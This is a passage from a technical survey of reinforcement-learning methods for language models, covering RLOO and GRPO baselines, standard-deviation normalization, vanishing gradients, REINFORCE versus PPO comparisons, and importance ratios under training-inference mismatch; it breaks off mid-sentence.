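The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on its own completion, but the damage is slight. Let bᵢ be the leave-one-out baseline and r̄ the group mean. The sum of all the rewards in the group is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and dividing by G gives r̄. Rearranging:

$$r_i - b_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

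Suppose that one completion out of four is correct. With the leave-one-out baseline, its advantage is 1 and each wrong completion gets −1/3. With the group mean, these values are 3/4 and −1/4. Every leave-one-out advantage is 4/3 of its group-mean counterpart, so the two updates point in the same direction, and raising the group-mean learning rate by a third makes them equal. The factor matters only if groups differ in size or if the loss contains another term that the factor does not rescale, such as GRPO's KL penalty.

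### How accurate a group average is

With right-or-wrong rewards, a policy that solves a prompt with probability p has a mean reward of p. The leave-one-out baseline estimates p from G − 1 completions, so its variance is:

$$\text{Var}(b_i) = \frac{p(1-p)}{G-1}$$

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 for groups of 8 and 0.13 for groups of 16, so a baseline that should be 0.5 will often be 0.3 or 0.7.

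These errors matter less than their size suggests. With a perfect estimate of the mean reward, the mean squared advantage would be p(1 − p). The leave-one-out baseline multiplies this by G/(G − 1), which is an increase of 100 percent for groups of 2, but only 14 percent for groups of 8 and 7 percent for groups of 16.

Whether the group baseline is better than none depends on the success rate p. Without a baseline, the mean squared advantage is p. If the length of the score is unrelated to the reward and the noise is much larger than the gradient, the leave-one-out baseline reduces the variance whenever p is greater than 1/G. For groups of 8, it reduces the variance almost ninefold at p = 0.9, and increases it by at most 14 percent on prompts that the policy solves less than one time in eight.

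The three-completion example is less favourable because the correct completion has the shortest score. Han and Hu's exact variance formula gives the following results when the algorithm averages over a whole group.

| Baseline | Variance, 8 completions | Variance, 16 completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0119 | 0.0059 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0120 | 0.0048 |
| True mean reward (0.5) | 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
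| Least-variance baseline (0.306) | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |

With eight completions, the error in the estimated mean cancels the benefit of subtracting it. A real policy spreads its probability over far more completions, so these numbers do not apply to it, but they show that subtracting a group average may not help. A critic can avoid this sampling error by learning from many prompts, if its predictions are accurate.

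### Groups that carry no signal

If all the completions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of this is:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each completion independently earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the probability that all completions in a group of 8 receive the same reward is less than 1 percent at p = 0.5, but 43 percent at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, and 92 percent at p = 0.99. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, every advantage in such a group is zero, even though all eight completions had to be generated.

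*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates how common such groups are on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems. The dataset records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems without a signal | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent, so the formula is accurate here. Each doubling of the group size helps less than the last. On 11.2 percent of the problems, the model's attempts either all succeeded or all failed, and Bay and Yearick count these problems as having no signal at any group size. That is a little pessimistic, since a model that fails a problem 64 times in a row may still have a success rate of a few percent on it.

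The waste tends to grow during training, as the policy learns to solve more of the prompts on every attempt. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the motive for much of the research on choosing prompts and allocating completions. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups without a signal and generates others to fill the batch. *ThinkPrior* (2026) instead aims to pick prompts of medium difficulty before generating anything. With eight completions, the chance of a mixed group is 99 percent for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 34 percent for one that it solves 5 percent of the time.

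These groups do not bias the leave-one-out estimate, which is correct on average with their zeros included. The whole gradient must therefore come from the mixed groups, so replacing the groups that contribute zero with groups for newly drawn prompts makes the average update larger without changing its direction. Resampling the same prompt until it yields a mixed group can change the direction, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

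Without a baseline, or with the batch mean, a group of eight correct answers still produces an update, but the update adds no information about which answers are better. It makes those eight completions more likely and makes everything the policy did not happen to write, including other correct answers, less likely.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of the G rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the standard deviation is:

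$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Bay and Yearick show how dividing by σ changes the update from a single group. Let s₊ be the average score of the correct completions and s₋ that of the wrong ones. The group's average update is σ²(s₊ − s₋) without the division and σ(s₊ − s₋) with it. Both updates move the policy from wrong completions toward correct ones and differ only in size. In a group of eight, σ² is 0.25 for an even split and 0.11 for a single correct answer, while σ is 0.50 and 0.33. The division thus narrows the relative gap between evenly split and lopsided groups. As *ThinkPrior* notes, it gives both kinds of group the same total squared advantage.

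Over many groups, this changes what the algorithm maximizes. The gradient of the expected reward for one prompt is ∇p. In large groups, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average GRPO update is:

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\right)$$

GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √p rather than the average success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent, or from 98 to 99 percent, counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent, though each adds the same amount to the expected reward.

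*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different weighting. Supervised learning usually maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The equivalent for right-or-wrong rewards is to maximize log p, whose gradient is ∇p/p. Hard prompts then get far more weight, but easy ones do not. *RL2ML* (2026) expands the logarithm as a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

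Maximum likelihood maximizes log p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. This expands into the series log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, summed over k ≥ 1, where (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so it is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The later terms matter when successes are rare.

Plain REINFORCE adds up the scores of the correct completions and divides by the total number of completions, while the maximum-likelihood version divides by the number of correct ones. With G completions, the maximum-likelihood version gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first G terms of the series. More completions therefore bring its objective closer to log p, whereas in plain REINFORCE they only reduce the noise.

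Small groups weaken both kinds of reweighting. The next table gives the factor that multiplies ∇p under each method, in the limit of large groups and for groups of eight completions.

| Success rate p | Leave-one-out | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, 8 | Maximum likelihood, large groups | Maximum likelihood, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
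| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because changing the learning rate can offset a common factor. With groups of eight, GRPO weights a prompt with a 1 percent success rate only 1.4 times as heavily as one with a 50 percent success rate, not five times. This is because most groups for the harder prompt contain no correct answer, and dividing by the standard deviation can't create a signal in them.

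None of this affects the direction of the average update for a single prompt. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about ordinary reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood, and it holds for GRPO's division too. If the policy could solve every prompt perfectly, all three objectives would have the same best policy. The weights matter because training stops before the policy reaches that point, and because improving on one prompt can make the policy worse on another.

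### The dispute over the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by each question's own standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, which they call a "question-level difficulty bias". Reinforcement-learning programs commonly normalize advantages across the whole batch instead, as REINFORCE++ does, so all prompts in a batch share the same divisor and their relative weights stay the same.

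Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") keeps only GRPO's subtraction of the group mean, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. GRPO also divides by the length of each completion, which reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this division.

When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its reasoning performance did not get worse. This is good evidence about the length term but weak evidence about the standard deviation, because the experiment removed both at once. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) removed them one at a time, in 80-step runs with a 1-billion-weight model on GSM8K. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, compared with 0.526 for the standard method. Its average lead is smaller than the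 difference between the two seeds.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue for keeping the division by the standard deviation, which they treat as a way of choosing a step size for each prompt. A gradient step is safe only if the gradient changes little over the step, so higher curvature requires smaller steps. In their model, the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. The policy can therefore take larger steps on prompts with low variance, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps on them larger.

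From this they prove a better convergence bound for GRPO than for REINFORCE, provided that the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4 (the maximum possible is 0.5). The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, a single correct answer per prompt, and prompts whose gradients do not interfere. Ge and colleagues measured this interference on GSM8K and found that it was small at first but grew during training. A better bound does not guarantee faster learning, since either algorithm may do better than its bound.

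Their experiments give the argument some support. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with and without the division, subtracting the group mean in both cases. The two versions performed alike for about 100 steps. By step 300, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. The division made no clear difference for a 7-billion-weight model that could already solve most of the training problems. This fits the theory, which predicts a benefit only when the prompts that still affect training differ in difficulty.

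Bay and Yearick found a larger effect in a simulation, where GRPO brought the hardest quarter of the prompts to a success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO only to 0.88. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not harm another. Part of the gap may come from step size, since GRPO divides every update by σ, which is never more than 0.5, and so at least doubles it.

The two sides largely address different questions. Liu and colleagues are right that the division changes the objective, and Ge and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the changed objective can be easier to optimize. Someone who wants the highest average success rate on the training prompts has no reason in principle to prefer GRPO's weights, but may still reach it faster with them. Maximum likelihood is a more direct way to give hard prompts more weight, and it doesn't also favour prompts that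 the policy already solves almost every time.

### Prompts whose reward hardly varies

Baselines reduce the noise in the estimate, but they can't help if the gradient itself is close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this happens whenever a prompt's reward hardly varies under the current policy, however low the reward is:

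$$\|\nabla J(x)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \text{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here L is the length of the completion, γ measures how strongly the weights affect the logits, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the prompt's reward. The gradient is the covariance of the reward and the score, so its size can't exceed std(r) times the typical norm of the score. The gradient must therefore shrink as the reward becomes more uniform.

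Suppose the policy writes the correct completion with probability 0.001. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that completion's logit is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. Supervised finetuning on the same completion would give a gradient of 0.999, a thousand times larger. Reinforcement learning is therefore very slow to learn behaviour that the policy almost never shows, even with exact gradients.

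Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks, by training the small models GPT-2 and T5-base with PPO. In three of the tasks, many prompts had a low reward that barely varied, and training did little to improve it. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised finetuning on the tasks where such prompts were more common. Neither a higher learning rate nor more random sampling solved the problem. The Adam optimizer did not help either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which the affected prompts still contribute almost nothing.

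A short stage of supervised finetuning worked best. On some tasks, after supervised finetuning on only 1 percent of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after supervised finetuning on all of them. This fits the usual reason for finetuning on written answers first.

Ge and colleagues later derived a tighter bound, but only for their simplified policy. It is proportional to the variance of the reward, which shrinks much faster than the two-thirds power in the earlier bound. GRPO's division partly makes up for this shrinkage, but only in groups that contain a success. At a success rate of 0.001, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight contain one.

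Modern pretrained models run into the problem less often on common tasks. Liu and colleagues tested several base models, from 1.5 billion weights up to DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 competition mathematics questions. With eight attempts per question, all of the models found enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen. This helps explain how R1-Zero could skip supervised finetuning when GPT-2 could not. Too much supervised finetuning can bring the problem back by making a model's completions too similar to one another. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 percent of GRPO groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

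## Controlled tests with rewards learned from human preferences

It takes experiments, not just the variance formulas, to find out how much noise a training run can tolerate. Ahmadian and colleagues cite half a dozen papers from 2016 to 2022 that found REINFORCE too noisy for text, or found that it failed with so many possible words to choose from. Their own comparison, on models finetuned with human preferences, found the opposite. The models had changed a great deal in the meantime, which may explain the different result.

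### Early results from machine translation

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues used REINFORCE to train small networks to translate sentences, write headlines and caption images. The reward was the overlap between the network's text and a human reference. For translation, they measured overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences the two texts share. When the networks started from random weights, REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time, because a random policy almost never writes text that earns a reward.

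They first trained the network on the reference texts, which in effect narrowed its choice at each position from 10,000 words to about 50. They then used REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each text and extended it in stages until it covered the whole text. This method, MIXER, reached a BLEU of 20.73 on German-English translation, compared with 17.74 for supervised training alone. REINFORCE could therefore improve text in 2015, but only if the network was already reasonably good.

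Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that such gains came from the reward. They trained a pretrained translation model further with REINFORCE, which raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every translation, BLEU rose to 30.72.

A constant reward gives a gradient of zero on average. Without a baseline, each update still makes the text the policy has just sampled more likely. A pretrained model mostly samples words that already have high probability, so most updates concentrate the probability further. Choshen and colleagues call this the "peakiness effect" and suspect that it produced the improvement. The model stopped learning when they shifted the rewards so that the expected reward was zero, which fits their suspicion.

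They also simulated the choice of a single word, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. REINFORCE made the correct word the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if that word had started out ranked second. In the real model, about half of the reference words that were not ranked first were ranked fourth or lower. They concluded that REINFORCE helps only a model that is already nearly correct.

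Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In one, the model had been pretrained on the same TED talk subtitles that were then used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it had been pretrained on a different collection of texts and had to adapt to the subtitles.

| Training after pretraining | BLEU, familiar texts | BLEU, new texts |
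|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, real reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, real reward and running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar texts there was little left to learn, so it's hard to tell a useful reward from a useless one. On new texts, the constant reward brought no improvement, and using a baseline nearly doubled the gain from the real reward. Minimum risk training, a related method that compares several translations of the same sentence, did better still, though its gradient is biased. Choshen and colleagues had found a real weakness, but they had tested for it on familiar texts, where REINFORCE had the least room to improve the model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all of these methods would fail if they started from random weights.

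### The argument from a strong starting model

Kreutzer later co-wrote *Back to Basics*, in which Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the old results came from weak initial models. A pretrained and finetuned language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, however large its vocabulary. This makes large, destructive updates unlikely, so using a critic to reduce noise isn't worth the added bias.

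The softmax formula gives this argument some support. For a single token with probabilities p, the average squared length of the score, measured on the logits, is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2\right] = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This is almost exactly 1 for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 tokens, and about 0.02 for a policy that puts 99 percent on one token. If the rewards have a similar spread, the second policy's updates have roughly a fiftieth of the first's variance at that token.

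The gradient is built from the same scores, so it shrinks too. Choshen and colleagues objected to the concentration of probability that Ahmadian and colleagues count in REINFORCE's favour. Whether it helps depends on how likely the model already is to write the better answers. The simulations assumed a single correct word at each position, which the model might hardly ever write. A request for advice has many acceptable answers, and a finetuned model already writes some that are better than others, so REINFORCE only has to shift probability among them. This is a plausible reason for the reversal, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not test it by starting from models of different strength.

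### REINFORCE against PPO, DPO and RAFT

The tests used Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on two standard tasks. In TL;DR, the model summarizes Reddit posts. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset consists of conversations with an assistant. Every model went through supervised finetuning first, and the reinforcement-learning methods used a learned reward model with a KL penalty.

The comparison included two alternatives to reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It takes pairs of answers that people have compared and minimizes

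$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one and σ the logistic function. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the starting point. RAFT (reward-ranked finetuning) generates several completions per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it as if a person had written it.

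The table gives the percentage of comparisons with the datasets' own answers that each method won, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 completions per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

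RLOO did best in every column, and PPO did worst in both dialogue columns. The row for REINFORCE with a running average is a more direct test of whether a critic is needed, because RLOO also generates four completions for each prompt, which takes longer. REINFORCE beat PPO by 3 points on summaries and by 9 and 23 points on dialogue, but DPO beat REINFORCE on dialogue with both models. Much of RLOO's success therefore depends on comparing several answers to the same prompt.

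RAFT uses the same four completions as RLOO, so the comparison is fair, and the gap between them on dialogue is small. Ahmadian and colleagues looked for a larger gap by strengthening the KL penalty and adding random noise to the rewards. RLOO was more robust than RAFT in both tests.

An example helps explain the result with noise. If four completions have rewards of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −0.4, RAFT trains only on the first. RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 1.20, −0.67 and −1.87, so it also learns from the two bad answers. If an error in the reward model raises the second reward to 2.1, RAFT switches entirely to the second completion, while RLOO's first two advantages change only to 1.27 and 1.40. Reward models often make errors of this size, which is a practical reason to prefer RLOO even where the win rates are close.

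### Taking PPO apart

To find out which parts of PPO mattered, Ahmadian and colleagues changed them one at a time. They began with how far PPO relies on its critic. PPO computes the advantage of token t from the changes in the critic's prediction V along the completion:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here s_t is the text before token t, r_t is any reward that arrives at that token, and V is zero after the last token. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage of a token is the change in the critic's prediction plus any immediate reward. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, which leaves the actual remaining reward minus its prediction from s_t. The critic is then only a baseline and cannot bias the gradient.

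When λ is between 0 and 1, the final reward's weight in a token's advantage is λ raised to the power of the number of tokens still to come. At λ = 0.95, a common choice, that weight is 0.6 percent for the first token of a 100-token answer. Any other information about the outcome enters that token's advantage through the critic.

With Llama on the dialogue task, they tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. In these runs, the bias from the critic's predictions evidently did more harm than the noise they removed would have. A more accurate critic would introduce less bias and might not be harmful, and researchers have since tried to fix critics.

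Next they turned off clipping, which made no meaningful difference to learning because clipping had affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average in every combination of model and dataset. The policy changed slowly, and its completions were nearly on-policy. Removing the importance ratio as well, with λ at 1, turned PPO into the "vanilla policy gradient" and if anything improved the results slightly. The finding applies to runs like these, since a system that reuses its completions for many updates, or trains on much older ones, would reach PPO's clipping limits more often.

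### Was PPO tuned well enough?

PPO's answers on the dialogue task averaged only 16.5 tokens, about one short sentence. It is hard to give a helpful answer in so few words, and OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT with PPO without its answers becoming this short. When training drifts towards very short answers, something has usually gone wrong that better settings might have prevented. If that happened here, the 23-point gap between REINFORCE and PPO partly reflects a failure of this particular PPO set-up.

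The dissection makes the gap look odd. With Llama, the vanilla policy gradient reached 52.3 percent and PPO 32.0, though the two differ mainly in λ and clipping. Since clipping made almost no difference, the critic's estimates or the tuning must account for most of those 20 points. The summarization result is easier to believe because PPO performed respectably there, trailing single-sample REINFORCE by only 3 points.

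PPO's difficulty of tuning is arguably a fair criticism of it. Someone with a limited budget cares about what a method achieves with reasonable effort, and REINFORCE has fewer settings to get wrong. But this is an argument about convenience, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that PPO is the wrong tool for learning from preferences.

The tasks also limit the conclusion. Summaries and chat replies are short, so a single reward is shared among relatively few tokens, and it matters little that REINFORCE can't single out the important ones. Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens is a harder test. GPT-4 judged the outputs instead of people, and its preferences may differ from theirs, for instance about length. The study also did not examine over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

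### A larger comparison

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, repeated the comparison on the same two tasks with many more methods. They thought the earlier study had explored too few settings, so they gave each algorithm a similar search over three of its settings, in more than 3,500 training runs. The policy was a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, smaller than either model in the earlier study. Two Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, judged its outputs against those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

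| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all four columns, with or without a baseline, which gives the 2024 ranking some independent support. The gaps are far smaller than the 23-point gap on Llama dialogue. DPO again did well, although this version collected new preferences during training. Actor-critic, an older method with a critic but no clipping, did about as badly as PPO. This suggests that the critic is the weak part, which agrees with the dissection.

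Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two methods is nearly 5. REINFORCE with a baseline probably does outperform PPO, which it led by 10 or 11 points with the larger judge. Its lead over plain REINFORCE could be due to chance, as could GRPO's 6-point lead over it on summaries.

Another problem is the judge, whose accuracy Spangher and colleagues put at 70 percent. If its errors were random, even a policy that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70 percent of the comparisons, yet several methods came close to that figure and GRPO exceeded it. The errors more likely favour the trained models, perhaps because the judge and the reward model both come from the Gemma family and have similar biases. Some policies also reached high rewards by repeating a fragment of a word, so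 the win rates are better evidence than the reward curves.

PPO was not fully tuned here either. The search covered its learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not λ or the critic's learning rate. If a poor critic was holding PPO back, this search could not have fixed it. Spangher and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments on the Tulu models, in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks. In *Back to Basics*, PPO lost to DPO by 30 points on dialogue with Llama. Since PPO can beat DPO when others tune it, better tuning would probably have improved its result in that experiment.

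### Other critic-free methods on preference rewards

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *ReMax*, whose method uses the reward of the greedy completion as its baseline. They point to three properties of preference training that PPO doesn't assume and therefore doesn't exploit. Generating another completion is quick compared with, say, another attempt by a robot, so an extra one for the baseline is practical. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the environment adds no randomness. And the reward is for the entire completion, so a critic has no intermediate rewards to learn from.

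None of this depends on a strong starting model, so it could hold even if that explanation turned out to be wrong. The properties are less likely to hold outside chat, because a policy that runs programs or searches the web may wait a long time for unpredictable responses. In the first version of the paper, posted in 2023, Li and colleagues reported that GPT-2 trained 2.2 times as fast with no loss in performance. That model had 137 million weights, too few for the result to show much about larger models, and the paper presented its claim about larger models as a hypothesis.

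Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, agree that the critic can be removed but object to how GRPO and similar methods replace it. They argue that normalizing advantages separately for each prompt, instead of over the whole batch, gives inaccurate estimates and encourages overfitting.

The objection is stronger with a reward model, because its outputs can differ by any amount. In groups of two completions, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns every unequal pair of rewards into advantages of 1 and −1. A pair with rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 then counts as much as one with 2 and 5. Under the usual interpretation of a reward model, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.2 percent of the time in the first pair and 95 percent of the time in the second. RLOO keeps this difference, giving advantages of ±0.01 and ±3. Dividing the whole batch by one number also preserves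 their relative sizes. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the division still magnifies small differences when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good.

Published experiments do use groups of two, including those in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which compare a new method with RLOO on preference rewards. They also test whether preference training damages a model's general knowledge and mathematics, which the 2024 comparison did not. But the 2026 paper's version of RLOO is PPO with leave-one-out advantages instead of a critic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such advantages combine easily with PPO's clipping. The name RLOO therefore now covers two algorithms, and a result for the clipped one is not a replication of what Ahmadian and colleagues found for plain REINFORCE.

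## Diagnosing collapsed runs: old samples and mismatched engines

REINFORCE's gradient formula holds only if the completions come from the exact policy being updated. Training systems can break this condition by using completions from older weights, or by sampling text with an engine that computes slightly different probabilities from the engine that computes gradients. Either problem can ruin a run that has been improving for hundreds of steps.

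### Policy lag and training-inference mismatch

Policy lag arises when sampling and training run at the same time. If they take turns, most of the processors wait for the slowest completion, and in programming tasks some completions take minutes and others hours. An asynchronous system keeps the processors busy with both sampling and training, but a completion that began under version 100 of the weights may then contribute to an update of version 108, which is a lag of 8. Splitting a large batch into several updates, as DeepSeek did, creates a milder form of the same problem.

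Training-inference mismatch can occur even with no lag. Most systems sample with an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. Both engines load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Just above 2, bfloat16 numbers are 0.015625 apart. If you add 0.0078125 to 2 twice, each addition rounds back down and the result is 2. If you add the two small numbers together first, the result is 2.015625.

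For most tokens the effect on the probability is tiny. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who described the problem using REINFORCE as their example, found that for some tokens in a 32-billion-weight model, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts, and a rounding difference can make the two engines choose different experts for the same token. Developers also knowingly add to the mismatch when they run the sampling engine at lower precision to save time.

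### What a collapse looks like

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a typical collapse. A REINFORCE run on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, improved for 280 steps. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 29 to 7 percent. The loss and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) became unstable along with the reward.

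The warning signs are not always so clear. In a GRPO run from the same study, the reward fell a long way before the gradient norm spiked. The estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies, which many practitioners monitor, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was falling. A falling reward is also not enough to diagnose the cause, because a bad learning rate or an exploitable reward can produce the same curve.

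### The importance ratio

The standard correction reweights the samples. Let μ be the policy that wrote the completions, π the policy in training, and s(y) the score of completion y under π. Multiplying and dividing by μ turns an average over π into an average over μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\, s(y)\,] = \sum_y \mu(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r(y)\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r(y)\, s(y)\right]$$

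The fraction π/μ is the importance ratio. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to generate a completion, that completion counts double. The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as μ can generate every completion that π can.

The trouble is that a completion's probability is a product over its tokens, and so is its ratio:

$$\rho(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

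Each token's ratio averages 1 under μ. If it has variance v at every position, its square averages 1 + v, and the square of the product over all T tokens averages (1 + v)ᵀ. The variance of the completion's ratio is therefore (1 + v)ᵀ − 1, which grows exponentially with length.

| Variance of each token's ratio | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 22,000 |
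| 0.01 | 1.7 | 21,000 | 10⁴³ |

The average ratio is still 1, but only because a few values are very large. With v at 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, a typical completion has a ratio of about 0.007 and contributes almost nothing, while an occasional completion with a very large ratio dominates its batch.

Most systems therefore multiply each token's score only by that token's own ratio. This keeps the weights close to 1 but leaves an error, because it omits the ratios of the other tokens. The earlier tokens' ratios correct for how likely the current policy is to reach this point in the text, and the later tokens' ratios correct for how it would continue. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularized Score Centering* that a token can have a different value under the two policies even if the only reward comes at the end.

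Suppose a policy starts each solution by choosing between algebra and trial and error. The old policy, which wrote the samples, got 20 percent of its algebra solutions right and 50 percent of its trial-and-error solutions. The current policy now gets 80 percent of its algebra solutions right. Algebra still looks like the worse choice in the old samples, so the update makes the current policy less likely to choose it. The ratio for the choice itself corrects for the difference in how often the two policies choose algebra, but not for the difference in how often their algebra succeeds.

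The size of the error depends on the product of all the ratios that the per-token version leaves out. If 1,000 ratios each differ from 1 by 0.1 percent in random directions, their product is typically off by about 3 percent. If they all differ in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2.7. A small, consistent drift between the policies is therefore much more harmful than random noise of the same size.

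### A first-order argument and its tests

Alibaba's Qwen team uses this reasoning in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* to explain when per-token training works. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1, and the per-token gradient equals the gradient of the true expected reward. This is what makes the per-token objective a first-order approximation. With π_old for the sampling weights as the training engine evaluates them, each token's ratio splits into two factors:

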